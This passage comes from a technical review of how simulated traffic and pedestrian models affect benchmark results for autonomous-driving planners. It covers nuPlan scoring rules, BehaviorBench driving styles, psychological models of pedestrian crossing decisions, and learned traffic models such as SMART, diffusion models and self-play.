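The effect of changing the traffic can also depend on how a benchmark scores the tested car. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* examines "log-coupled" rules, which compare the tested car with the recorded one. The paper's own catalogue of 25 rules includes two of these. One is violated whenever the tested car is more than 2.4 metres from where the recorded car was at that moment. The other allows four metres but also checks the car's heading.

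Suppose the recorded driver used the left lane of an empty two-lane road, and a planner drives in the right lane with identical speed, comfort and safety. The planner breaks the 2.4-metre rule for the whole drive. The recorded drive gets full marks on this rule however badly the human drove, because its distance from itself is always zero.

The researchers ran their planner in 150 scenes and compared it with the replayed human drive. It scored 10.1 percentage points lower on the two log-coupled rules but only 0.04 points lower on average across 16 rules about safety and traffic law. It still did worse on some of those 16, including one about driving on surfaces not meant for cars. Counting all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human drive in 44 scenes and better in 32. Counting only the 16 safety and traffic-law rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. The IDM traffic was the same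 throughout, so the choice of rules alone changed the planner's overall result from worse than the human drive to roughly equal.

The researchers suggest that log-coupled rules, which reward following the recorded drive, partly explain the score changes in both nuPlan studies. As simulated drivers become more reactive, the recorded drive becomes harder to follow, and these rules take off more marks. But the researchers also state in the same paper that nuPlan's closed-loop score contains no log-coupled rules. The explanation therefore can't work for nuPlan as they give it, though it may apply to other benchmarks.

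One part of nuPlan's score measures the tested car's progress as a share of the distance that the recorded driver covered. The car doesn't have to follow the recorded path, but it can lose marks if the simulated traffic delays it more than the real traffic delayed the human. Progress marks fell for 11 of the 13 planners in SMART traffic on Val14, which fits this explanation. They would also have fallen if the planners were too timid among less passive drivers, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

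### When a planner's forecast suits the traffic

Many planners predict what the cars around them will do, and the simulated drivers determine whether those predictions come true. In the clearest example, Distelzweig and colleagues compared two planners that choose between candidate paths from the same generator. SPDM predicts that other cars will keep their present speed and direction. BIBeR makes its predictions with a neural network trained on human driving, then adjusts them for how other drivers might respond to its own plan.

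In the 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, SPDM scored higher than BIBeR among IDM drivers (84.1 to 81.2), but BIBeR scored higher among SMART drivers (70.0 to 63.4). A developer who had tested only with IDM drivers would have concluded that BIBeR's more elaborate forecasts were not worth the effort.

Distelzweig and colleagues think this is because IDM drivers don't behave like the humans the network learned from. For forecasts a tenth of a second ahead, the constant-speed assumption was more accurate than the network in every kind of traffic, but by a smaller margin among SMART drivers. In SMART traffic, a version of BIBeR that first used constant-speed forecasts to filter out bad paths still scored higher than the unfiltered version on three of the four sets of scenes. The exception was interPlan's set of lane changes.

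This could have contributed to the results of both nuPlan studies. PDM-Closed also assumes constant speed, and its Test14-hard score fell in both studies when the researchers replaced the IDM. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would not account for why PlanTF's score rose in only one of them.

### From cautious to aggressive

Replacing the IDM with a learned model changes many things about the simulated drivers at once. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* presents BehaviorBench, a 2026 benchmark that lets testers change the driving style without changing the underlying model. The researchers trained one neural network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. In each training run they varied the size of the penalties and gave the network their values as input, so it learned a range of styles. A tester can then set the penalties to get a particular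 kind of driver.

The researchers defined three driving styles. The network incurs a penalty for speeds above 45 metres per second in the aggressive style, 20 in the normal style and 10 in the cautious style. It also incurs a penalty when its time to collision with the car ahead falls below one, three or eight seconds, respectively. The basic penalty for a collision is a tenth as large in the aggressive style as in the other two.

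Five planners were tested in 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
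|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 15.7 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| SMART, used as a planner | 28.1 | 36.8 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Self-play planner | 45.1 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play planner | 57.1 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |

Of the three driving styles, every planner scored lowest among cautious drivers. A cautious driver in this benchmark leaves large gaps, drives slowly and may wait at the entrance to a junction for the whole scene, blocking everyone behind. PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, reached its goal in 8.7% of scenes among cautious drivers and 21.3% among aggressive ones.

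The planners also caused collisions, about twice as often among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones. PDM-Closed caused them in 6.9% of scenes with cautious drivers and 3.4% with aggressive ones. For SMART, used as a planner, the figures were 35.7% and 17.9%. The researchers suggest that SMART models yielding drivers poorly.

The table also shows that learned traffic isn't always harder than IDM traffic. In these scenes, four of the five planners scored clearly higher among SMART drivers than among IDM drivers, and the fifth, the IDM planner, scored about the same. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, though, all five scored slightly lower among SMART drivers.

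The self-play planner learned to drive among copies of itself, and it performs best among them. It caused collisions in 0.5% of the interactive scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, 4.0% when IDM drivers did, and 21.2% in log replay. Some of the replay collisions may be false alarms. The difference between 0.5% and 4.0% is harder to dismiss, and it did not shrink steadily with more training. A developer who tested this planner only among copies of itself would have concluded that it almost never caused collisions.

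The choice of traffic also changed which planner scored higher. In the randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed scored 63.9 among IDM drivers and the self-play planner scored 58.1. PDM-Closed also scored higher among SMART drivers and in log replay. The self-play planner scored higher among aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, with 52.3 against 47.7 among the cautious drivers.

These numbers measure how sensitive the planners are, but they are a poor guide to what would happen on a particular road. The researchers chose the three styles by setting penalties, and did not measure how common such drivers are. The three styles scored 0.68 or 0.69 in the interactive scenes on a standard measure of resemblance to recorded traffic, about the same as the IDM (0.67) and below SMART (0.74) and the recordings (0.80). In one scene a cautious driver reversed at a junction to make room for an aggressive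 one. The benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, and its pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements whatever the style of the drivers around them.

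## What does it take to model a person as a decision-maker?

A simulated pedestrian that makes its own decisions, unlike a replayed or rule-based one, has to estimate where the car is and how fast it is coming, decide what to do, and then move as a human body can. People also differ, so the tester needs a way to give each simulated person individual traits. Researchers at the University of Leeds and their collaborators did most of the work described here, and nearly all of it concerns a person crossing a road where there are no traffic lights.

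### Seeing the car

A simulator stores the exact position and speed of every car, and in the simplest models the pedestrian uses those numbers. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) add random error to them to imitate human eyesight. They assume that a pedestrian judges a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, and that her estimate of this angle has a random error of the same typical size at every distance.

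The effect is large for distant cars. If her eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground, a car 64 metres away is only about 1.4 degrees below the horizon. An error of, say, 0.1 degrees then changes her distance estimate by about 4 metres. At 16 metres, the same error changes it by less than 30 centimetres.

She also sees the car repeatedly, and the model uses a Kalman filter to combine these observations. This is a standard method for estimating position and speed from a series of noisy measurements. Her estimates therefore improve as she watches, but they are never exact.

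### Adding up the evidence

The next step comes from laboratory psychology, where researchers have long modelled simple choices as a running total of noisy evidence. When the total reaches a threshold, the person acts. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, applied this idea to a pedestrian at the kerb:

dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + noise

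A is the evidence in favour of crossing, and she sets off when it rises above a threshold A′. The term s(t) is the evidence that seeing the car adds or subtracts at each moment, and α is the rate at which old evidence fades. Unlike in the model with blurred eyesight, she has exact information about the car, and all the randomness is in the noise term.

The contribution of the car is:

s = arctan[m × (T − T₀)]

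T is the car's actual time to arrival, adjusted up or down for the car's distance, its braking and any signal such as flashing headlights. T₀ is the value of T at which seeing the car counts neither for nor against crossing, and m is a scaling factor.

The arctangent limits s to between −1.57 and 1.57. *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) explains why some limit is necessary. When a car brakes to a standstill, its time to arrival becomes infinite, so without a limit every simulated pedestrian would step out the instant the car stopped, whereas real people take varying amounts of time. Giles and colleagues also tested a more elaborate model, in which the pedestrian first decides separately whether she can get across in time and whether the car is stopping for her. It fitted the data worst of their three models, although they suspected that their software had not found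 the model's best settings.

### One decision at a zebra crossing

Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets at a simulated zebra crossing. A car appeared when they turned to look. They pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and their viewpoint then moved over the road at 1.31 metres per second. The best fit had α = 1.84, m = 0.59, T₀ = 1.64 seconds and a threshold of 0.84.

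Suppose a car appears 64 metres away at a steady 50 km/h, so that it will arrive in 4.58 seconds. The model assumes pedestrians expect this speed, so no adjustment is needed and T is also 4.58. The car's first contribution is arctan[0.59 × (4.58 − 1.64)], or about 1.05, and the evidence begins to rise. But the evidence fades as it builds up, and the car contributes less as it gets closer. Without noise, the total would reach 0.33 after half a second, peak at about 0.43 after 1.25 seconds, and then fall. The peak is only half the threshold, so the pedestrian goes early only if noise adds another 0.4 or so. With the fitted settings, swings of about 0.33 in either direction are typical, so some pedestrians go early and others don't.

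If the noise pushes the total over the threshold one second after the car appears, the car is still 3.6 seconds away. She needs about 2.2 seconds to clear the nearer lane, so she is out of the car's path with more than a second to spare. If she hasn't started crossing by the time the car is less than 1.64 seconds away, the car's contribution turns negative and the total drops. After the car has passed, s jumps to its maximum and she soon crosses behind it. The model therefore produces a cluster of early crossings and a cluster of late ones, with few in between, and the participants showed the same pattern.

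A car that appears 32 metres away at 25 km/h will also arrive in 4.58 seconds, but the adjustment for distance reduces T to 2.86, and its first contribution is only 0.62. Like the participants, the simulated pedestrian is less likely to step out in front of this car than the faster one. The rule-based pedestrian who crosses whenever the car is more than four seconds away would step out in front of both cars.

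The participants also crossed earlier in front of a braking car than the growing time gap alone would explain, which suggests that they recognised braking as a sign that the driver would yield. In a second experiment, 40 people walked across a projected street, and flashing headlights had about the same effect as an extra 0.94 seconds before the car arrived. With two settings refitted, the model predicted the average crossing times here to within 0.38 seconds, about as well as in the first experiment.

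The model by Pekkanen and colleagues sometimes makes a pedestrian cross when the car is so close that almost no participant crossed. This is its most worrying error for safety testing, because some near misses in a simulation would then come from the model rather than from human behaviour. Pekkanen and colleagues think their simplifications may be the cause, including using one set of parameters for all participants.

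Similar models exist for drivers turning across oncoming traffic. The model in *How Sure is the Driver?* has a second threshold for deciding to wait, whereas a waiting pedestrian in Pekkanen and colleagues' model has not decided to go yet. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, the thresholds shrink as time runs out, so the driver needs less evidence to decide.

### Learning to cross within human limits

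Pekkanen and colleagues chose which cues their pedestrian uses and how she combines them. Another approach is to specify what she wants and what she can't do, and let a computer find the best behaviour within those limits. Psychologists call this computational rationality. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this, over tens of thousands of simulated crossings.

The simulated pedestrian gets 20 points for crossing safely and loses 20 for a collision. She also loses a little for every second, and some for looming, the unpleasant sight of a car growing rapidly in her view. Once she decides to go, she starts moving after a delay that averages 0.6 seconds and varies between crossings.

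The researchers trained four versions of the model and compared them with the 20 people in the headset experiment. A simulated pedestrian with perfect eyesight and no dislike of looming crossed immediately in all 14 scenarios, because every gap was just long enough. Its average crossing times were wrong by 2.90 seconds. Adding only noisy eyesight reduced the error to 1.30 seconds, adding only the dislike of looming reduced it to 0.94 seconds, and adding both reduced it to 0.34 seconds.

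Noisy eyesight also made the simulated pedestrian more willing to cross in front of faster cars, although nobody had programmed this. Earlier researchers had described this habit as a misjudgement, but Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that it may be the best strategy for someone with human eyesight. They can't fully explain why, but suspect that estimates of arrival time are less reliable for slower cars when the true time is the same. They were also surprised that, in the version with both limits, more visual noise made the pedestrian cross slightly sooner. So even when people have written all the rewards and limits, the behaviour a computer learns from them can be hard to explain, which is a disadvantage for an engineer who needs to know why a pedestrian stepped out.

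The same neural network can simulate many different people because its inputs include the amount of visual noise and how strongly a person dislikes looming. Fitting these two numbers to each participant separately improved the match a little, but using one pair for everyone did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. People may still differ, since fourteen crossings per person are too few to measure how, and the real crossing times varied more than the simulated ones.

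Pressing a button also leaves out the effort of walking. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a later version with a mechanical model of walking, in which the pedestrian has to weigh the effort of hurrying against the time she saves. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), the pedestrian and the driver learn together, and both have limited eyesight and limited movement. The researchers compared versions of this model with recordings from a real crossing without traffic lights. Limits on movement made changes of speed smoother, and limits on eyesight made behaviour more cautious and varied. The version with both came closest to the recordings. The model draws each person's limits from a distribution estimated for the whole population, which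 avoids measuring every individual many times.

### Guessing what the driver will do

At a real crossing, a pedestrian decides what to do partly by guessing what the driver will do, and the driver makes the same kind of guess about her. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents the COMMOTIONS model, which combines several psychological theories and includes this guessing. The model can simulate either the pedestrian or the driver.

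A COMMOTIONS pedestrian sees the car through noisy eyesight and a Kalman filter. She repeatedly considers a few possible changes of speed, including no change, and values each one as follows:

V(a) = Σ P(b|a) × V(a|b)

Here a is something she could do and b is something the driver could do. V(a|b) measures how well things would turn out for her if she does a and the driver does b. It rises with progress and falls with effort and danger. P(b|a) is the probability that the driver does b if she does a, which she judges from how the car is moving and what would suit the driver.

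Suppose that, for a pedestrian, stepping out is worth 0.8 if the driver yields and −1 if he doesn't, and waiting is worth 0.3 (these numbers are invented). If she thinks there is a 90% chance he will yield, stepping out is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, which is better than waiting. At 60%, it is worth only 0.08, so waiting is better. The values build up over time as she repeats the calculation, and she changes her speed only when an alternative has beaten carrying on by more than a set threshold.

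Markkula and colleagues wanted the model to reproduce five habits of real road users:

- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- They also slow down before crossing in front of one that isn't.
- They often set off before a yielding car has stopped.
- Some drivers brake harder than necessary and stop well short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
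- Others speed up to claim priority.

The simplest version looked only half a second ahead and produced just two of these habits. Simulated drivers began to stop short once they could look further ahead and consider how the pedestrian would respond to their braking. Noisy eyesight explained why pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that isn't yielding. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate the car's time to arrival as to underestimate it, but overestimating can get her killed, so it makes sense for her to slow down when unsure.

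Only the version with all the parts produced all five habits, although its drivers sped up less than real ones do. The researchers then compared its predictions with people's behaviour in two experiments. In one, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing between two cars. In the other, 32 pairs of people met 1,280 times in total as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators. The model predicted fairly well how the time gap and the presence of a zebra crossing affected who went first. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data used to adjust the model, because the researchers had not adjusted it to match these results.

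However, they had removed settings that left a simulated person stuck, such as a pedestrian who stayed at the kerb after the car had stopped for her. This was reasonable, but a tester who uses the model has to check for the same fault, because a pedestrian who never crosses can't be hit. Markkula and colleagues also accept that quite different theories might explain the same behaviour.

### Two pedestrians and two cars

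*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2026) compares the COMMOTIONS pedestrian with the CARLA simulator's built-in pedestrian in a test of driverless cars. The CARLA pedestrian walks to its destination without deciding whether it is safe to cross. The paper pairs each pedestrian with two vehicle controllers. One is CARLA's own, which follows the lane and brakes according to fixed thresholds. The other is Autoware, an open-source driving system that detects the pedestrian through simulated sensors and plans its own path.

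A car approached a zebra crossing on a straight, empty road at 30 km/h. The pedestrian started two metres back from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. For each combination of arrival time and controller, the researchers sampled five COMMOTIONS individuals, ran each one four times, and ran the CARLA pedestrian 20 times, for a total of 320 runs.

Cars hit the CARLA pedestrian several times, mostly at arrival times of 10 and 14 seconds, but never hit the COMMOTIONS pedestrian. The COMMOTIONS pedestrian crossed before the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and nearly 100% at 18 seconds, consistent with the general finding that people are more willing to cross when they have more time. The CARLA pedestrian showed no clear trend, and with the CARLA controller it usually crossed first even at 6 seconds. In that combination, the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than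 80% of runs. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrian, the car braked that hard in fewer than 20% of runs at every arrival time, and almost never with Autoware.

The simple pedestrian therefore made the vehicle look worse. Simple IDM drivers often make a planner look better, because their braking can hide its mistakes. CARLA's pedestrian doesn't compensate in this way. A crude model can make the system under test look better or worse depending on what the model leaves out, so a tester can't assume that results from simple simulations are too optimistic.

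Some of those collisions may not be false alarms. A car should give way at a zebra crossing, and one that initially had 10 seconds to respond and still hit someone may have a real fault. CARLA's controller can yield to pedestrians only by making an emergency stop. The COMMOTIONS pedestrian may have hidden this weakness by waiting, as a careful adult would but a child or someone looking at a phone might not.

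The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. 160 collision-free runs show only that the collision rate is below about 1.9%, with 95% confidence, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles. That formula assumes independent runs, but these included repeated runs by the same individuals. The trend in who crossed first seems to resemble human behaviour, but the researchers did not compare it with people at an identical crossing.

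### Finding the dangerous moments

Wang, Dogar and Markkula next looked for encounters in which a believable pedestrian would come close to being hit. They sampled 100 COMMOTIONS individuals and, for each one, searched for the arrival time between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the shortest post-encroachment time (PET). The search used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier results. They ran 60 trials for each individual, all with the CARLA controller, which is easier than Autoware to run in large batches.

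Eight of the 100 individuals had an encounter with a PET below 1.5 seconds, which the researchers counted as dangerous. Most of these encounters began with the car 6 to 10 seconds away. None of the eight was in danger every time, even when the car's arrival time was the same, because chance affects what a COMMOTIONS pedestrian perceives and decides. Some slow, cautious walkers had their shortest PETs when the car started more than 15 seconds away, because they set off late and crossed slowly, but those PETs were still around 4 seconds.

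A test that used a single average pedestrian, or that ran each individual only once, could easily have missed all eight. The 8% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the individuals and on a search for each one's worst moment, so it isn't an estimate of how many people are dangerous pedestrians.

### Tuning the brakes

The last experiment used such encounters to tune one setting in the CARLA controller, the distance at which it begins an emergency stop. The researchers looked for the value that delayed the car least while keeping every PET in a set of encounters at 1.5 seconds or more and every braking rate at 2.5 m/s² or less.

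They did this separately with three sets of eight encounters. The first set was the dangerous encounters from the search. The second used COMMOTIONS individuals with random arrival times. The third also used random arrival times, but with a rule-based jaywalker that can dash into the road, freeze in the middle or turn back. Then they tested the original car and the three tuned ones against the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the worst arrival time the search had found for that person.

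| Encounters used for tuning | Mean PET | Shortest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters eliminated every post-encroachment time (PET) below 1.5 seconds and also reduced hard braking and delay. Tuning on random encounters gave slightly smoother driving but left some dangerous cases. Tuning on the jaywalker gave the car a much longer braking distance. That car kept its distance from everyone, but it braked hard more than twice as often as the car tuned on dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters and had five times the delay. Wang, Dogar and Markkula call it over-cautious and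 conclude that tuning on human-like danger balances safety and efficiency better than tuning on exaggerated danger.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards it. Two of the three tuning sets and all the test pedestrians came from COMMOTIONS, so only the jaywalker-tuned car was tested on a kind of pedestrian that was not used in its tuning. The overlap is greatest for the car tuned on dangerous encounters, whose eight tuning cases were also among the 100 test cases. Those eight were the only ones in which the search had found a PET below 1.5 seconds. The increase in the shortest PET to 1.80 seconds therefore shows mainly that the tuning worked on the cases it was meant to fix.

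Seen this way, the jaywalker-tuned car did rather well. It kept every PET above 1.5 seconds with unfamiliar pedestrians, while the car tuned on random COMMOTIONS encounters did not. Its frequent hard braking is a better reason to reject it than its extra delay, which was only about a fifth of a second per encounter. Its caution is excessive only if people who dash, freeze or turn back are rare enough to ignore, and a test using only COMMOTIONS pedestrians can't show whether they are.

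Chance may account for some of the improvement in all three tuned cars. The search kept each individual's shortest PET from 60 trials, and repeating the same encounter would usually give a less extreme result even with the car unchanged. If the figures for the original car come from the search rather than from fresh runs, they overstate its danger. This would not affect the comparison between the tuned cars.

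The study is also narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. It has one pedestrian, one car and one crossing, and the tuning changed a single number in a basic controller. The search and tuning did not include Autoware, so a planner that already yields might gain much less. COMMOTIONS leaves out groups, eye contact and local customs. A fairer comparison would test all the tuned cars against a pedestrian model that none of them had been tuned on, and check that model against recordings of people at the same kind of crossing.

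## How are simulated people learned from recordings?

Most learned models of road users start from recordings, unlike the pedestrian models from Leeds, which start from a theory of how people see and decide. Developers train a neural network on many hours of recorded traffic until its output resembles what the recorded people did. They don't have to work out why drivers slow down beside an ice-cream van, but the network has little information about situations that the recordings don't contain. Most of the models below learned from nuPlan or from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of about half a million nine-second traffic scenes, and researchers have tested them mainly on vehicles.

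### Copying the next move

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. It treats driving or walking as a long list of examples, each of which pairs a situation s with the action a that the recorded person took next. Rahmani and colleagues give the general form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

N is the number of examples, π_θ is the model with adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the model's action and the recorded one.

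The choice of penalty affects what the model learns. Suppose that in some situation half the recorded pedestrians walked at 1.4 metres per second and half stood still. If ℓ is the squared error, the best single answer is 0.7 metres per second, a speed that none of them walked at. A model can instead give a probability to each possible action, with a penalty (cross-entropy) that is high when the recorded action had a low probability. The best answer is then 50% for walking and 50% for standing.

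A second problem appears only when the model runs. It is trained on situations that real people got into, but in simulation each of its actions changes its next input. For example, a simulated driver might end up 10 centimetres too far to the right after half a second. That error is harmless, but if recorded drivers were rarely in that position, the model has few examples of how to get back, and its next error may be larger. After sixteen more decisions, the car may be on the pavement. Researchers call this problem covariate shift. For testers, it means that some of the dangers in a simulation come from the model's drift and not from anything a human driver would do.

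### A vocabulary of short movements

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) predicts the next half-second of movement using a method borrowed from language models, which predict the next piece of text.

The researchers first cut the recorded paths into half-second pieces, grouped similar pieces and kept one example from each group. These examples form a vocabulary of short motions, such as 4.5 metres straight ahead or 3 metres bearing slightly left. The version Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan has 1,024 motions. Eight seconds of driving becomes a sequence of 16 motions.

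A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then gives every motion in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each road user, it bases these probabilities on that user's past motions, the nearby pieces of road, and the motions of other road users within 50 metres. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the motion the real person made. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 3.0 if p is 0.05.

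At each step, all the road users choose their next motions at the same time, based on what has happened so far. A driver waiting to turn and an oncoming driver can therefore both decide to go, and neither can respond to the other until the next step.

In nuPlan, SMART reads the scene every half-second, including the last second of movement, and picks one new motion for each simulated vehicle. The simulated vehicles respond to the tested car only through these readings. If the tested car begins to brake just after a reading, the others carry on as if it hadn't for almost half a second, in which a vehicle moving at 9 metres per second covers almost 4.5 metres. Real people also react late, but their delay varies with attention and surprise, while SMART's depends on when the event falls between readings.

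### When the likeliest motion always wins

SMART assigns probabilities to possible motions, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. It can draw at random, so that a motion with a 20% probability is chosen a fifth of the time. It can also always choose the most probable motion, as Hagedorn and colleagues did to keep the simulation deterministic.

Always choosing the likeliest motion can remove behaviour that the model has learned. Suppose a driver is waiting to pull out of a side road, and the model gives him a 20% chance of going in each half-second. If the software draws at random from the model's probabilities, his timing varies between runs, and he pulls out within two seconds in 59% of them. If it always takes the likeliest motion, he never pulls out, because waiting has a probability of 80% every time.

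He would still react to the tested car, since a big enough change in its movement could make going his most likely choice. But the same action by the planner always gets the same response, and the planner can exploit that, as it can with IDM drivers. People learned from recordings are still predictable unless the simulation picks their actions at random, using the probabilities the model has learned. Fixing the random seeds would keep those runs repeatable.

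Random draws need some limit, because a vocabulary of a thousand motions contains many that make no sense in a given scene. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) draws from the 48 most probable motions. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller vocabulary and draws from the top five, and reports that this usually resembles recorded traffic better than always taking the most probable one. However, the limit removes rare behaviour along with nonsensical motions, and rare behaviour may be what a safety tester most wants to see.

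### Movement out of noise

Diffusion models, better known for generating images, don't need a vocabulary. In training, the software adds random noise to recorded paths, and the network learns to work out what the noise was. The loss in *nuPlan-R* is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x̃, c, k)‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, x̃ is the noisy set of paths, c is the map and k is the noise level. To generate traffic, the network starts from noise and removes a little at a time until plausible paths remain. It removes noise from everyone's paths together, so one car can slow down as another merges.

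However, a finished path is as fixed as a recording. If the network generates eight seconds of traffic and the tested car brakes partway through, the remaining seconds are out of date. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to follow only the first few steps of the path, read the scene again and generate a new path.

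*nuPlan-R* follows an earlier model called Nexus, which takes in changes while it is still generating. Each road user has a separate noise level for each moment, low for the known past and high for the future. When the tested car brakes, the software replaces the car's state with the real one and marks it as nearly noise-free. In the remaining steps, the network adjusts everyone else's future to match, so the car behind can slow down even though its plan is already half generated.

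A comparison in *nuPlan-R* supports this design. A diffusion model without such updates had an 8.9% rate of collisions with the tested car over eight seconds. The rate was 1.75% for Nexus, 1.45% for the drivers in *nuPlan-R* and 1.53% in log replay. The models also differ in other ways, and *nuPlan-R* includes some replayed cars, which may partly explain why its rate is close to that of log replay.

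Generated paths can also be implausible. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports that, on two datasets, only 32% and 62% of scenes generated by Nexus were free of collisions, off-road driving and physically impossible movement. Extra optimisation during generation raised those shares to 72% and 82%. A scene fails if even one vehicle does, so the failure rate per vehicle is much lower, but a tester still has to look at many failed scenes.

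### Training on the model's own mistakes

Closed-loop fine-tuning is meant to reduce covariate shift. After ordinary imitation training, the model takes its own earlier outputs as input and learns to correct the errors it makes.

It is hard to decide what counts as a correction. Suppose the recorded car turned left at a junction and the simulated one turns right. Both turns are reasonable, but training the simulated car to return to the recorded path would teach it to swerve across the junction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the practice run close to the recording. At each step, the software takes the model's 32 most probable motions and picks the one that ends closest to where the recorded road user went. It then trains the model to prefer the motion, out of its whole vocabulary, that brings it closest to the recorded path. The model still makes small errors of its own, so it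 practises recovering from them.

Fine-tuning brought a modest but consistent gain. On a Waymo benchmark that scores resemblance to recorded traffic from 0 to 1, a fine-tuned version of SMART with 7 million parameters beat an ordinary version with 102 million. When the model always took the most probable motion in the practice run instead, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Wu and colleagues had tried to prepare SMART for drift by adding random errors to the recorded paths, but this didn't help in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so it seems that a model has to train on the errors it really makes.

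This method keeps simulated people close to human behaviour because every correction moves them towards something a human did. It also ties them to one outcome per scene, a limitation that *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) criticises. If a recorded driver slowed for a pedestrian who crossed briskly, the recording does not show what he would have done if she had hesitated.

Reinforcement learning makes the model less dependent on the recordings by rewarding good outcomes, such as staying on the road, whatever the recorded person did. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of it on one traffic model. Two standard methods cut the collision rate from 12.4% to 8.7% and 7.5%, but they also made the simulated traffic less like recorded traffic. In 256 runs of one scene, a car that had ended up in many different places before this training ended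 up in only a few afterwards. A third method, which penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, cut the collision rate to 9.3% without lowering the realism score.

A 12% collision rate within eight seconds is far above anything on real roads. Much of the reduction therefore corrects unrealistic behaviour. The loss of variety is harder to justify, because a simulated driver who always picks the most cautious option is less likely to crash but no more like the people a driverless car will meet.

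Some faults come from the recordings themselves. A recording car can't see everything, so it may film the vehicle in front braking for an obstacle that is out of view. The data then contain the braking without its cause, and a model can learn that cars sometimes stop for nothing. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, leave such a model as it is and add a second network that judges its choices. They trained the judge on the model's own simulated runs, which they had labelled automatically with rules about safety, traffic law and physical possibility. During a simulation, the judge gives each candidate motion a score R between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts the probabilities:

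new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βR)

The setting β controls how strongly the judge's scores affect the choice of motion. With β = 2, the scores increase the weight of a motion rated 0.9 about fivefold relative to one rated 0.1. The method reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%. But hand-written rules define which motions count as reasonable, so the method will also suppress violations that real people commit, such as driving through a red light. A tester who wants those violations in the simulation would have to add them back.

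### Practising against copies

In self-play, copies of one network share a simulated road and learn from rewards. The method needs maps and starting positions, but examples of human behaviour are optional, so *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) can use it to prepare drivers for a city where nobody has recorded any. Other road users react during training, which gives the network far more practice at interaction than a recording can offer.

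A network trained only by self-play doesn't pick up human habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a network rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of the network can adapt to such a convention, but a human driver would not expect it. In their own experiment, the most obvious sign of the problem was that cars trained by pure self-play hurried. They finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while cars that also had some human data to copy took 6.4 seconds, kept longer distances and gave way more at junctions.

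That human data came to only 30 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first cloned it, then ran self-play with an added penalty:

L = L_RL + λ × D(τ‖π)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and D measures how far the network's action probabilities π are from those of the clone, τ. λ controls how strongly training keeps the network close to the clone. Training took 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of experience.

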